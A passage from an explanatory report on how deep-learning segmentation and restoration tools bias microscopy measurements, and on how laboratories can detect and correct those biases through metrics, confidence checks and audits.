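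PhD students who knew this kind of image then outlined 560 nuclei in 20 images, using only the DNA dye. When they worked slice by slice in the program Napari, their nuclei were on average 32% larger in volume than the lamin B1 outlines. The nuclei were 59% too large in 3D Slicer. That program also showed the students side views, where the blur is worst, and filled in the slices they had skipped.

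A 32% excess in volume is easy to miss. If it were spread evenly over three dimensions, each nucleus would be only about 10% too wide, because 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1 is about 1.33. Much of the excess was in the depth direction, which is hard to see in flat slices. Sonneck and colleagues found the same fault in a public benchmark dataset whose outlines came from experienced researchers.

They then trained three programs on the Napari outlines and, separately, on the lamin B1 outlines. These are the average errors in volume on 18 new images, measured against lamin B1:

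| Program | Trained on hand-drawn outlines | Trained on lamin B1 outlines |
|---|---|---|
| EmbedSeg | 30% too large | 4% too large |
| Cellpose | 24% too large | 13% too large |
| StarDist-3D | 18% too large | 15% too large |

Better labels removed most of EmbedSeg's error but little of StarDist's. Sonneck and colleagues attribute StarDist's remaining error mainly to the restricted shapes it can draw. Cellpose's figures are less informative because it correctly detected only 98 of the 292 nuclei.

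The hand-drawn labels also distorted measurements of shape. Sonneck and colleagues summarised each nucleus with eight numbers and compared them with the lamin B1 values using r². In their version, 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means the results were less accurate than assigning every nucleus the average. For the most important shape number, EmbedSeg scored 0.38 after training on hand-drawn outlines and 0.96 after training on lamin B1. For volume, the scores were −0.29 and 0.95.

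As with cell counts, the error would cancel in a comparison if every nucleus were too large by the same factor. Sonneck and colleagues leave the question of whether the factor is the same to later studies, but there is reason to doubt that it is. If blur adds 2 micrometres to the height of every nucleus, and a drug makes flat nuclei round up from 5 micrometres tall to 10, the software measures 7 and 12. The doubling in height then looks like a 71% increase.

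### Why the usual test would not catch this

Developers normally test a network on images it has not seen, but the same people often label both the training and test images. Suppose the students had also outlined the nuclei in the 18 test images, again making them 32% too large. The EmbedSeg model trained on the students' outlines overestimates nuclear volume by 30%, but it would appear to be only 2% too low (1.30/1.32). The model trained on lamin B1 overestimates volume by 4% but would appear to be 21% too low (1.04/1.32), so a laboratory relying on this test would choose the less accurate model.

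Adding annotators solves part of the problem. One person's measurement of a nucleus can be written as

drawn size = true size + shared bias + personal bias + random slips.

Averaging over many people reduces the last two terms but not the shared bias. Where no biological reference exists, Sonneck and colleagues recommend having several experts annotate the same images, or one expert annotate them repeatedly, and checking how well the results match. That would expose careless work and personal habits, but not an optical illusion that affects everyone. Their reference has a milder form of the same weakness. They used lamin B1 outlines for both training and testing, so if those outlines are slightly too large, the scores will not reveal the error.

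Simulated images can provide another independent reference because their creator knows the true size of every cell. *Quantitative microbiology with widefield microscopy* used simulations, along with some real experiments, to study bacteria, which are so small that optical blur matters a great deal. Both traditional and machine learning methods gave biased cell sizes.

### One expert's habits

An annotator's personal bias can determine whether a study finds an effect. Segebarth, Griebel and colleagues (2020), in *On the objectivity, reliability, and validity of deep learning enabled bioimage analyses*, asked five neuroscientists to mark nuclei containing cFOS, a protein that becomes more abundant in neurons after activity. The signal is often faint, and the experts disagreed substantially about which nuclei to mark.

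Segebarth and colleagues trained 20 networks on the labels of single experts, four for each of five experts. They trained another 36 on consensus labels, which an algorithm estimated from the labels of all five experts. They also built nine ensembles, each combining the outputs of four consensus networks.

They then used all of these to analyse images of the hippocampus from 20 mice. Some mice had stayed in their home cage, and others had returned either to a box they had explored before or to one where they had received electric shocks. In the CA1 region, every network detected more nuclei with cFOS in the mice returned to a box than in those that stayed in their home cage. The consensus networks and ensembles also detected that these nuclei were significantly brighter, but none of the four networks trained on expert 1's labels did. A laboratory that had used only those labels could have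 trained the network four times, got the same result each time, and taken the agreement as confirmation that brightness had not increased.

A labelling habit can hide a change in brightness. Suppose a field contains 80 faint nuclei, each with a brightness of 20, and 20 bright nuclei, each with a brightness of 60, and learning makes 20 of the faint nuclei bright.

| Annotator's habit | Before learning | After learning |
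|---|---|---|
| Marks every nucleus with any signal | 100 nuclei, mean brightness 28 | 100 nuclei, mean brightness 36 |
| Marks only clearly bright nuclei | 20 nuclei, mean brightness 60 | 40 nuclei, mean brightness 60 |

A network trained on one annotator's labels would measure brighter nuclei but no change in their number, while a network trained on the other's would measure twice as many nuclei but no change in brightness. Each would score well when tested against its own annotator's labels.

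Consensus labels made the results more consistent. Segebarth and colleagues made 30 comparisons across five brain regions, two measurements and three pairs of mouse groups. No network trained on a single expert's labels matched the majority result in all 30. The ensembles were much more consistent, and their effect sizes varied significantly less. However, all nine ensembles were trained on the same consensus labels, so they could agree even if those labels were wrong. The behaviour of the mice and earlier research both support an increase in cFOS, but neither establishes how large it should be.

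The size of an effect remained uncertain even with consensus labels. Segebarth and colleagues also analysed images from other laboratories, including one set from mice that had unlearned a fear. That laboratory's own expert found 3.9 times as many cFOS nuclei in these mice as in the controls. The ratio was 2.3 with ensembles trained from scratch on consensus labels and 1.9 with ensembles adapted from the first study's networks. All three differences were statistically significant, so a reader who checked only significance would miss the disagreement.

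### Which labelling errors do the most harm

Vădineanu, Pelt and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Annotation Errors*, deliberately introduced errors into training labels and measured how much worse the networks trained on them performed. They used simulated images of large HL60 cells and much smaller granulocytes, because the correct labels for these images are known exactly, and also real tissue images. They scored the networks with the Dice coefficient, which measures pixel overlap. The study is also a chapter of Vădineanu's 2025 thesis, *Deep learning solutions for domain-specific image segmentation*.

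| Error in the training labels | Effect on the simulated images |
|---|---|
| Up to 30% of cells left out | Little effect on two of three networks, and a 10% lower score for the third |
| Small cells of the wrong type included | Less than 1% lower, even with 70% of them included |
| Large cells of the wrong type included | 23% lower on average for each additional 10% of them included |
| Outlines expanded or shrunk | Up to 5% lower for large cells and 19% for small ones |

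Large cells of the wrong type did so much damage because each one covers many more pixels than the small cells the network was supposed to find. Missing cells did little harm, probably because they were chosen at random. If annotators skip 30% of cells regardless of appearance, 70% of similar cells are still labelled correctly. But real annotators are more likely to skip faint or crowded cells. Almost every faint cell may then be labelled as background, and the network may learn to leave them all out. Removing cells at random therefore provides little evidence about the effect of this more dangerous kind of omission.

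Vădineanu and colleagues did not test merged cells, and their set-up was unlikely to detect the harm. Their networks separated cells from background but did not distinguish individual cells, and a merger barely changes a pixel score. How much a labelling error matters therefore depends on what the laboratory wants to measure.

### Images that contain other images

Restoration software, which removes noise or blur, can introduce errors even when the labels are perfect. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy recording. A restoration network produces one of them based on patterns in its training images, and these patterns help if the new sample resembles the samples in those images. Laine, Jacquemet and Krull (2021), in *Imaging in focus*, warn that a network applied to very different data is likely to "hallucinate structures not present in the sample".

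The effect on brightness is easiest to see in a simplified case. Networks often learn by minimising the squared difference between their output and a clean image. The best strategy is then to output the average of all the clean values that could lie behind the recording, giving more weight to values that were common in training. If the training values and the noise both follow bell curves, this average is

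restored value = w × recorded value + (1 − w) × training average,

where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²), τ is the spread of the training values and σ is the spread of the noise. As the noise increases, w falls and the training average counts for more.

Suppose the training cells had an average brightness of 100, with τ = 20, and the noise in a new experiment is also 20, so w = 0.5. Untreated cells with a brightness of 100 stay at 100. If a drug raises the brightness to 140, the restored value averages 120, so half of the effect disappears. If the noise is 40, w is 0.2 and the restored value averages only 108. The software can also create a false difference between two groups of cells that both have a true brightness of 140. If the noise is 20 in one group's images and 40 in the other's, the restored values average 120 and 108.

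Real networks also use the surrounding pixels, which gives them more information but makes the distortion harder to predict. Buhn, Adunur and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of deep learning approaches for extreme low-SNR image restoration*, cut large images into squares so the networks could process them. The networks changed the brightness of neighbouring squares by different amounts, leaving visible seams. Buhn and colleagues wrote software that adjusts each square to match its neighbours, which makes the seams much less visible but does not show which square had the right brightness.

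In their comment on avoiding a replication crisis, Laine and colleagues tested a network trained on the wrong kind of image. They used the network to restore a noisy picture of actin, a protein that forms long filaments in cells. They then compared the result with a clean picture of the same cells, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical images.

| Image | Similarity to the clean picture |
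|---|---|
| Noisy original | 0.44 |
| Restored by a network trained on actin | 0.88 |
| Restored by a conventional algorithm | 0.83 |
| Restored by a network trained on nuclei | 0.63 |

The network trained on nuclei raised the score from 0.44 to 0.63, but Laine and colleagues judged that it had failed to restore the image correctly. A laboratory that checked only for a higher score would have accepted the result.

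A high score can also hide an error in a single cell. *On the Utility of Virtual Staining for Downstream Applications* (2025) describes networks that predict a fluorescent stain from an image of unstained cells. The predicted images closely resembled the real stain according to two standard scores, but one showed two clearly separate cells as merged. Segmentation software could therefore count one cell too few even if it processed that image perfectly.

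In *Imaging in focus*, Laine and colleagues advise against measuring brightness on restored images. They suggest using the restored image to find or outline the objects, then measuring their brightness on the raw image. They are particularly wary of measuring the ratio between two colours, since restoring each colour separately can distort it. Their advice protects brightness measurements much better than counts and shapes. If restoration has merged two cells or smoothed a jagged edge, the outline will contain that error, and measuring brightness on the raw image will not correct it.

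### When richer images give worse results

Most image analysis networks were developed for ordinary colour photographs. In *Anatomy of a Failure*, Oh, Kwark and colleagues (2026) tested how well such methods work on infrared images, which record the chemical make-up of tissue. They imaged prostate slices at ten infrared wavelengths, then stained the same slices with pathologists' standard pink and purple dyes and photographed them. They trained the same type of network on each set of images to recognise tumours.

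The network trained on the infrared images classified only 76.4% of the test images correctly, compared with 83.9% for the stained images, even though the infrared images should have had the advantage. To check whether the infrared images lacked necessary information, Oh and colleagues used another network to convert them into imitation stained images. A classifier trained on these imitations reached 83.2%, so the infrared images did contain the information, but the first network had not learned to use it.

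The network trained on infrared images had learned to rely almost entirely on colour, which here means the mix of infrared wavelengths. When Oh and colleagues averaged each infrared image into a single spectrum, erasing all the shapes in it, and retrained the network, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. With the stained images, the same treatment lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. They attribute the infrared network's reliance on colour to networks' tendency to learn simple patterns first. The infrared spectrum alone was enough to classify about 83% of the training images, which left little pressure to learn the shapes of glands and cells.

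This averaging predictably makes small tumours harder to detect. If a tumour fills 5% of an image, averaging reduces its effect on the spectrum to a twentieth. The infrared network was much worse than the other network at detecting tumours that filled little of the image. In a study of early cancer, it could miss more tumours in one group of patients just because that group's tumours were smaller.

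Oh and colleagues point out that they would have missed the problem if they had tested only the infrared network, since 76% looks respectable for a difficult task. Methods designed to make networks more robust helped only modestly, and the best of those that did not use the imitation stains reached 80.4%. The study shows that a laboratory cannot assume that a network that works well on photographs will make good use of a scientific instrument's data, but it covers only one tissue and one task, so it does not show how often this happens elsewhere.

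### Ideas to test and data used as evidence

The imitation stains helped in the infrared study, but the predicted stain merged two cells in the virtual staining study. Whether such an image is safe to use depends on what it is used for next. *Keeping generative artificial intelligence reliable in omics biology* (Burger, 2026) proposes asking how to use a generative tool so that an undetected hallucination does not lead to a false discovery. Omics is the large-scale measurement of genes, proteins and other molecules.

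Burger separates output that researchers will test from output they use as data. If software suggests 100 proteins that might bind to a target, the laboratory makes them and tests whether they bind. A bad suggestion wastes time and money, but the experiment should expose it. If software generates the measurements themselves, a hallucination becomes part of the evidence, and no later step is designed to catch it.

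Restored images are harder to classify, because they mix real measurements with generated detail. Interviewed for *Generative AI Could 'Invent' Biological Discoveries That Don't Exist* (Öz, 2026), Burger said that the usual problem is real data corrupted by a hallucination somewhere in a long computation, and that investigators will have trouble noticing this unless they understand in depth how the software worked. A restored film is a suggestion when a biologist uses it to decide where to point the microscope next, but it becomes evidence if the biologist publishes cell sizes measured from it.

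Burger argues that generated data can be fairly safe as a comparison group, because hallucinations should make the controls more varied, so that a study misses real effects instead of finding false ones. That holds only if the errors do add variety, and a network that pulls values towards an average reduces it. Suppose real treated and control samples both have a standard deviation of 10, with 20 samples in each group. A difference of 5.6 is then 1.8 standard errors, which falls short of the usual threshold for significance. If generated controls have a standard deviation of only 5, the same difference is 2.2 standard errors, which exceeds the threshold. A laboratory would have to compare the spread of its generated controls with that of real ones before relying on Burger's argument.

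### When restored images can be measured

Biologists have good reasons to accept some of these risks. The light needed for a bright, clear film may harm the cells, and restoration lets researchers use less light or take pictures faster. *Distinct actin microfilament localization during early cell plate formation*, for example, used it to reduce laser exposure while filming dividing tobacco cells.

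Image restoration may allow much shorter exposures, but how much shorter depends on the sample. Buhn and colleagues compared five restoration methods on 17,568 pairs of dim and bright images. For actin, with exposures 100 times shorter than normal, the best method raised the similarity score from 0.37 to 0.68. For earthworm tissue, with exposures 600 times shorter, the best method raised it only from 0.08 to 0.18. Even that score may be too high, because the earthworm training and test images were all pieces of one large picture. Buhn and colleagues also caution that tiny distortions can change a biological interpretation without much affecting the standard scores.

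A common check is to train a restoration network several times and see whether the results agree. *DeepCristae, a CNN for the restoration of mitochondria cristae* describes a network that sharpens images of the folds inside mitochondria. Ten training runs gave very similar results, which shows that the method is stable. But all ten networks learned from pieces of the same 24 images, so they could share an error, just as the four networks trained on expert 1 did. The paper warns that using DeepCristae on other structures may give invalid results.

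A stronger check compares the restored image with a good image of the same sample. Hajiabadi, Mamontova and colleagues (2022) used this check in an experiment on living zebrafish embryos, described in *Deep-learning microscopy image reconstruction with quality control reveals second-scale rearrangements*. They wanted to film how clusters of RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA, change within seconds. At every position in the embryo, they first took a few short exposures and two long ones of 200 milliseconds. They then filmed using only short exposures and trained a separate restoration network for each position.

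Hajiabadi and colleagues used the long exposures to find how far they could reduce the light. At 10-millisecond exposures, the restored images were prone to errors. At 20 milliseconds or longer, they matched a long exposure about as well as two long exposures matched each other, which is the best match one could reasonably expect. The protocol excludes any position where the restoration fails this test. With 50-millisecond exposures, the team could record a full three-dimensional image every 2 seconds instead of every 6.

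The long exposures cover only the start of each film, so they cannot rule out an error that appears later, for instance if the clusters take on a new shape. Hajiabadi and colleagues therefore also examined still images of chemically preserved cells, which they put in order using a marker for genes that briefly visit the clusters. The images showed the same sequence as the films, in which the enzyme gathered in a cluster and became active, and the cluster then stretched out, all within about 10 seconds.

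## Do benchmark scores and confidence values warn of wrong measurements?

Many laboratories cannot take a good reference image of every sample, which the zebrafish team was able to do. They rely instead on a published benchmark score, which measures how well a program did on other people's images, or on the confidence values that come with its output. A program can have a high benchmark score and high confidence values and still produce a biased measurement.

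### From outlines to a score

A predicted outline counts as a hit if its IoU with a reference outline reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5. Suppose an image contains 100 nuclei, and a program makes 80 hits, 10 false alarms and 20 misses. Its precision is 0.89 and its recall is 0.80. Two common scores combine the hits, false alarms and misses into a single number:

| Score | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
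| F1 | 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses) | 0.84 |
| Threat score | hits / (hits + false alarms + misses) | 0.73 |

F1 and the threat score weight false alarms and misses equally, so you can't tell from either score whether a program counts too many objects or too few. A program with 80 hits, 10 false alarms and 20 misses reports 90 nuclei in an image that contains 100. A program with 80 hits, 20 false alarms and 10 misses gets the same scores but reports 100 nuclei in an image that contains 90.

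Neither score is much of a check on size, either. If a program draws every nucleus with 1.9 times its true area, each IoU is 1/1.9, or 0.53. Every nucleus then counts as a hit at a threshold of 0.5, and the program gets a perfect F1 of 1.00 even though its areas are 90% too large. *UCell* (Kuang, Scalon and Yu, 2026) acknowledges that F1 does not separate good hits from poor ones, and also reports an overlap score for each cell.

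### One name for several formulas

Readers cannot always tell which formula a paper used. Hirling, Tasnadi and colleagues found five definitions of "average precision" in the literature and six of "mean average precision" (*Segmentation metric misinterpretations in bioimage analysis*, 2023). Average precision originally meant the area under a curve of precision against recall. Drawing that curve requires a confidence value for every object, which very few cell segmentation programs provide.

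Some papers use the name for the threat score, others for ordinary precision averaged over several IoU thresholds, and others for precision multiplied by recall. At a single threshold, these formulas give 0.73, 0.89 and 0.71 for the program in the table. A reader comparing two papers could easily mistake a difference between formulas for a real improvement.

The confusion may have started with the 2018 Data Science Bowl, whose web page described the threat score as an average precision. Miao and colleagues still called the threat score "average precision" in 2026, but they printed the formula, so a careful reader will not be misled.

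Papers also differ in how they combine results from several images. Suppose a program finds 810 of 900 cells in one image and 50 of 100 in another, without false alarms. Pooling all the cells gives a threat score of 0.86, but averaging the two scores gives 0.70. Hirling and colleagues consider pooling suitable when the images are similar or the number of cells varies a lot between them, and averaging suitable when the images are diverse but contain similar numbers of cells.

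Hirling and colleagues rescored the entries to three competitions, including 2,263 entries to the Data Science Bowl, and found that the rankings changed substantially with the formula, the threshold and the way of averaging. They recommend that researchers use the name "threat score" where it applies and state the thresholds, the averaging method and whether they scored pixels or objects.

### What a single score can hide

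A clearly defined score can still be the wrong one for a measurement. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) collects such problems from 62 experts and the wider research community. It groups 37 sources of these problems into three categories: treating the task as the wrong kind of problem, choosing a poor score, and applying or reporting a score badly.

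Scoring a counting program by pixel overlap, as the Dice coefficient does, treats the task as the wrong kind of problem. Suppose an image contains one large cell of 1,000 pixels and two small ones of 50 each. A program that outlines the large cell perfectly but misses both small ones has a Dice coefficient of 0.95. A program that finds all three cells, outlining the small ones perfectly but covering only 800 pixels of the large one, gets 0.90. The program that missed two of the three cells therefore gets the higher score.

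Small objects also make overlap scores hard to interpret. If a square object is 30 pixels wide and the predicted outline is one pixel too far to the left, the IoU is 0.94. For an object 3 pixels wide, the same shift gives 0.50. A low score for bacteria may therefore reflect tiny errors in position that do not affect the count.

Reinke and colleagues also warn that averages can hide poor performance on some groups, for instance when one patient supplies most of the images and the program works well only on that patient. This may be the most damaging problem on the list for a comparison between two conditions. Suppose two models are tested on 100 cells in sparse tissue and 100 in dense tissue.

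| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse tissue: hits, false alarms, misses | 80, 10, 20 | 98, 10, 2 |
| Dense tissue: hits, false alarms, misses | 80, 10, 20 | 62, 10, 38 |
| F1 over all 200 cells | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Cells reported in sparse tissue | 90 | 108 |
| Cells reported in dense tissue | 90 | 72 |

Model A misses cells at random, and model B misses them mainly where they are crowded. A laboratory then uses both models to compare healthy tissue, which has 100 cells per field, with a tumour, which has 300. If the error rates stay the same, model A counts 90 and 270 cells, which gives the correct ratio of 3. Model B counts 108 and 216, a ratio of 2. Model A's F1 score is no higher than model B's, but a separate score for each kind of tissue would have revealed the difference.

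Many evaluators choose their metrics out of habit. Reinke and colleagues asked the organisers of 138 image analysis competitions, held between 2018 and 2022, why they had chosen their metrics. In 24% of the competitions, the organisers based the choice on common practice in the field.

### How good are current models?

General-purpose segmentation models have improved greatly. Several of the best are microscopy adaptations of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta trained on about a billion outlines in ordinary photographs. In *Cellpose-SAM*, Pachitariu, Rariden and Stringer report that their model substantially outperforms "inter-human agreement" and approaches the limit set by a human consensus.

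Suppose two annotators each depart from the consensus on 10% of cells, and on different cells. They would disagree with each other on about 20%. A model that matched the consensus perfectly would disagree with either annotator on only 10%, so it would score better than a second human. Such a model would make fewer random mistakes than one person, but it could still repeat any mistake that most annotators share, such as drawing nuclei too large.

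Independent tests support much of the praise. Miao and colleagues took their own fluorescence images of cultured cells and found that Cellpose-SAM and two other SAM-based models, μSAM and CellSAM, scored comparably to human experts. In *Revisiting foundation models for cell instance segmentation*, Archit and Pape (2026) tested general models on 36 datasets covering four kinds of task. Cellpose-SAM ranked among the top three for all four, even though they were presenting a competing method.

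But Cellpose-SAM's scores on single datasets ranged from 0.155, for mouse embryos, to 0.898, for a set of microbial images. Archit and Pape averaged the threat score over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so a program that found every cell and drew each with an IoU of 0.78 would score only 0.60. Strict scoring does not explain all the low scores, because on images of plant roots Cellpose-SAM scored 0.161 while μSAM scored 0.507. A model with a high average ranking is therefore worth trying first, but the ranking is a poor reason to trust its measurements on a new sample.

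Kuang and colleagues also found that scores dropped steeply on unfamiliar images. Cellpose-SAM had an F1 of 0.89 on test images from the Cellpose dataset but only 0.27 on MUSC, a dataset from a public cell-tracking collection. Its precision on MUSC was 17% and its recall 71%, so it would report about four times as many cells as there were. All five models they tested did badly on MUSC, including their own, UCell, which did worst.

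An overcount that large may be obvious to anyone who looks at the images. Another dataset in their study, PBL_HEK, produced errors that would be easier to miss:

| | Cellpose-SAM | UCell-768 |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Precision | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Recall | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Cells reported for every 100 present | about 54 | about 138 |

The last row is recall divided by precision. The counts are approximate because the printed F1 scores do not exactly match the other figures. Recalculating F1 gives 0.61 and 0.60, which are also nearly equal. A laboratory choosing between these models by F1 would see almost no difference, although one would report more than twice as many cells as the other.

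Developers' comparisons can rank models differently than independent comparisons do. *CellSAM* reports that the model beat general Cellpose models in almost every comparison. These tests used held-out images from the CellSAM team's collection, and the ready-made model in them was the older Cellpose cyto3. Archit and Pape ranked CellSAM below the other leading microscopy models overall, and it scored lower than cyto3 on the phase contrast images of Miao and colleagues. The developers' and independent results could all be correct, since each describes a particular set of images.

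The settings can matter as much as the choice of model. SAM3, a recent general-purpose model, takes a written description of what to find. On nuclei from the Data Science Bowl, it scored essentially zero with the prompt "nucleus", 0.37 with "cell" and 0.51 with "bright spots". *Synthetic data enables human-grade microtubule analysis with foundation models for segmentation* reports that Cellpose-SAM, at its default settings, found nothing in 27% of images of microtubules, the thin protein filaments inside cells. SAM3, given the prompt "thin line" and tuned on ten synthetic images, scored 0.74 on real ones, close to the human score of 0.80.

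Some mismatches with the training data are easy to check for. Cellpose's documentation gives the range of cell diameters in its training images as 7.5 to 120 pixels, so a laboratory can see whether its cells fall outside that range. But no documentation could cover every stain, tissue and drug effect.

Scores for outlines also don't show how a model's errors affect the biological results. When Miao and colleagues sorted intestinal cells into types, 20 types formed a clean group with at least one of six models, but only 14 did with all six. Only Mesmer, a model designed for tissue, separated the interstitial cells of Cajal, rare cells that help control gut movement, but it also had the highest share of cells in mixed groups. Cellpose-SAM missed more cells with dim nuclei near blood vessels than μSAM and CellSAM did, so a study of those cells could be badly wrong even if the model scored well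 on the rest of the tissue.

Li (2026), a doctoral thesis by one of CellSAM's developers, argues that researchers should design and evaluate segmentation as a measurement system, with scores matched to the biological question. This would mean reporting the error in the count for each condition when counting cells, and the error in area when studying cell size.

### Can confidence values reveal mistakes?

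If software could flag its own bad results, people would have to check only those. The simplest confidence value comes from classification, in which a network assigns each image to one of several classes. The network calculates a raw score z for every class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j).

When an image classifier uses the softmax function to convert its raw scores into numbers that add up to 1, the largest number serves as the confidence. With two classes and raw scores of 3 and 0, the confidence is 95%. The numbers add up to 1 even when the image belongs to neither class, so an image unlike anything in training can also receive a confidence of 95%.

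Researchers test confidence values with a risk-coverage curve. They sort the results from most to least confident and keep only the most confident ones. Coverage is the share of results they keep, and risk is the error rate among those. Suppose a network classifies ten images and gets two wrong. If the two wrong answers have the lowest confidence, the risk is zero until coverage passes 80%, and then rises to 20%. If the wrong answers have the highest confidence, the risk starts at 100% and falls to 20%. Averaged over the ten coverage levels, the risk is 3% in the first case and 49% in the second, although the network is 80% accurate in both. This average is the area under the risk-coverage curve, and lower is better.

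Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, used it to compare nine ways of calculating confidence. They tested them on chest X-rays, skin lesions, lung nodules and fluorescence images of cells, with shifts such as new hospitals, new laboratory batches, blur and noise. These are some of the results for the fluorescence images, as percentages:

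| Confidence method | Familiar conditions | New batches | Degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax value | 13.3 | 32.4 | 55.6 |
| Largest softmax value, averaged over random versions of the network | 12.6 | 31.8 | 56.5 |
| ConfidNet, an extra network trained to estimate confidence | 21.9 | 61.9 | 63.7 |

The area depends on accuracy as well as confidence, so part of the rise from left to right comes from the classifier making more mistakes on unfamiliar images. But users most need warnings on those images, and the warnings did not make up for the lost accuracy.

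No specialised method from the literature consistently beat the largest softmax value. Monte Carlo dropout, which averages over random versions of the network, gave the best overall results, but its advantage was small. The A-Lab used a similar technique to choose between crystal phases. Bungert and colleagues also found that a method could perform best on images from one hospital and poorly on those from another. They concluded that none of the methods they tested could reliably prevent silent failures.

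### When several networks disagree

The best evidence in favour of automatic warnings comes from segmentation. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compared failure detection methods on five collections of three-dimensional medical scans, with realistic differences between training and test data. The method that consistently performed best was also one of the simplest. It trains several networks, segments the same scan with each, and averages the Dice coefficient over every pair of results. A low average suggests that the segmentation has failed.

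A warning based on disagreement between networks could save a lot of work. Suppose segmentation has failed on 100 of 1,000 scans, and 80 of those failures are among the 200 scans on which the networks disagree most. A person who checks and corrects those 200 lowers the failure rate from 10% to 2%. Checking 200 scans at random would catch only about 20 failures and lower the rate to about 8%. The software can also check every scan in a large study, which people rarely have time to do.

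The networks agree on the 20 failures that remain in this example, which makes these failures look trustworthy. If every network has learned from the same labels to merge the same two nuclei, their results match perfectly. If only some of them merge the nuclei, the Dice coefficient barely changes, so a cell biologist would do better to compare the number and positions of the objects that each network finds.

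Ranking images by confidence also doesn't help with an error that affects every image equally. If a program draws all nuclei 30% too large, discarding the least confident half of the images leaves the same 30% error in the rest. Confidence values are much better for finding occasional bad results than for finding a consistent bias.

### Quality control without reference outlines

Newer tools try to judge the outlines themselves, whichever program drew them. *MARC* (2026) describes one for spatial transcriptomics, where reference outlines are expensive and the true cell boundary may be unclear. An earlier tool, SegQC, learned from outlines that experts had corrected, and methods based on a model's own uncertainty need access to that model. MARC needs neither expert corrections nor access to the model. Its developers ran several segmentation methods, calculated how well they agreed, and trained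 a network to predict that consensus from an image and a proposed set of outlines. A laboratory can then estimate the consensus without running every method.

The estimate depends on the consensus being correct. In the tests by Miao and colleagues, the three SAM-based models agreed with each other more than with the other programs, probably because they share the same foundation model. If three related models merge two cells and a fourth correctly separates them, a majority vote favors the wrong answer. Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the programs have different designs and training data.

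Other checks compare the segmentation with the stains. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) segments nuclei in brain tissue, then measures how much of the fluorescent signal the outlines cover and checks whether each object carries the marker of a single cell type. The paper says that segmentation of individual objects cannot in general be assessed fully automatically, but argues that these measures are useful for images with many stains. They should expose missed nuclei and mergers between different cell types. However, an outline that merges two neurons would cover all of their signal and contain only the neuronal marker, so it could pass both checks.

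Simple summary statistics can improve as the segmentation gets worse. Ishaque and colleagues note that splitting cells raises the cell count, while merging them raises the number of transcripts per cell. A laboratory that treats either number as a sign of good data could choose the wrong outlines. Ishaque and colleagues also write that, without a reference, users often have no clear guidance on judging segmentation quality.

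The result also depends on how a laboratory responds to a warning. Suppose a drug makes half of the treated cells round up, reducing their area from 200 to 100 square micrometres. The average area of the treated cells falls by 25%, to 150. The round cells are unlike those the software was trained on, so a confidence filter discards 40 of every 50 of them and keeps all the flat ones. The average of the remaining treated cells is 183, and the drop appears to be only 8%. The filter may have removed many badly drawn outlines, but it has also removed most of the cells on which the drug worked. Zenk and colleagues describe failure detection as a way to find segmentations that people should exclude or correct by hand. Correcting them is much safer when comparing treated and untreated cells.

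## How can a laboratory detect and correct a biased measurement?

A laboratory can find out how wrong its software is by remeasuring a random sample of its own images with a more reliable method. Laine and colleagues argue that anyone who uses a model made by others is responsible for testing it on their own images, because developers usually report a model's performance on images similar to its training data. They think a laboratory can almost always obtain some reference data. With a properly chosen sample, the laboratory can correct a biased result as well as detect it.

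### How to run an audit

1. Pick fields of view at random within each experimental condition, using a random number generator.
2. Hide the file names and shuffle the conditions together, so that the person measuring the fields can't tell treated from control.
3. Have that person measure each chosen field by a better method, without seeing the software's answer.
4. Subtract the reference value from the software's value in each field, and average these errors separately for each condition.
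5. Correct the result, or discard it if the errors vary too much for a useful correction.

The person auditing the software's output should check whole fields, because checking only the outlined objects reveals false detections and mergers but not nuclei that the software missed entirely. The auditor also shouldn't know which dishes were treated, since someone who expects a drug to kill cells may be less willing to count a doubtful nucleus in a treated dish.

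The reference method has to be better than the software at the particular measurement under study. People can usually tell two touching nuclei apart, so hand counts are a reasonable check on software that merges them. Hand-drawn outlines would be a poor check on nuclear volume, because the students in the lamin B1 study drew nuclei about a third too large. A laboratory studying volume would need a marker like lamin B1 in the images it audits.

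### When an audit finds no errors

An audit that finds nothing wrong still leaves room for some errors. If a share p of all outlines is wrong, the chance that n random checks find only correct ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

If n checks reveal no errors, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for n above 30 to surgeons who report operations without complications. If a laboratory checks 100 outlines and all are correct, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3%. Lowering that limit to about 1% takes 300 correct outlines with no errors.

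The bound applies only to the condition that was checked, so 300 correct outlines from control dishes give no bound for treated dishes. The checks must also be independent, and checks on 300 nuclei from three fields are not, because errors tend to occur together in crowded fields.

A bound of 3% can also be too loose for rare cells. The error that hid most of the vessel cells in the colon study affected only 2% of the cells with the epithelial marker, and 100 random checks would miss it 13% of the time. Once an audit has found an error, the rule no longer applies, and an ordinary confidence interval is needed instead. Two errors in 100 checks, for example, are compatible with a true error rate of 0.2% to 7%.

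### Correcting an average

In the report's opening example, a drug pushes cells together without killing any, and the software counts an average of 83.3 nuclei per treated field instead of 100. If the laboratory has photographed 500 treated fields and the software's counts have a standard deviation of 15, the usual 95% interval is 83.3 ± 1.3, which lies far below the true value.

Somebody now counts 25 of these fields by hand, chosen at random. The software's count minus the hand count averages −16.7, with a standard deviation of 8. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe how to combine the two sets of counts:

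corrected mean = software's mean over all fields − its average error on the audited fields.

Here that is 83.3 − (−16.7) = 100.0. The 95% interval extends on either side by

1.96 × √(s_e²/n + s_f²/N),

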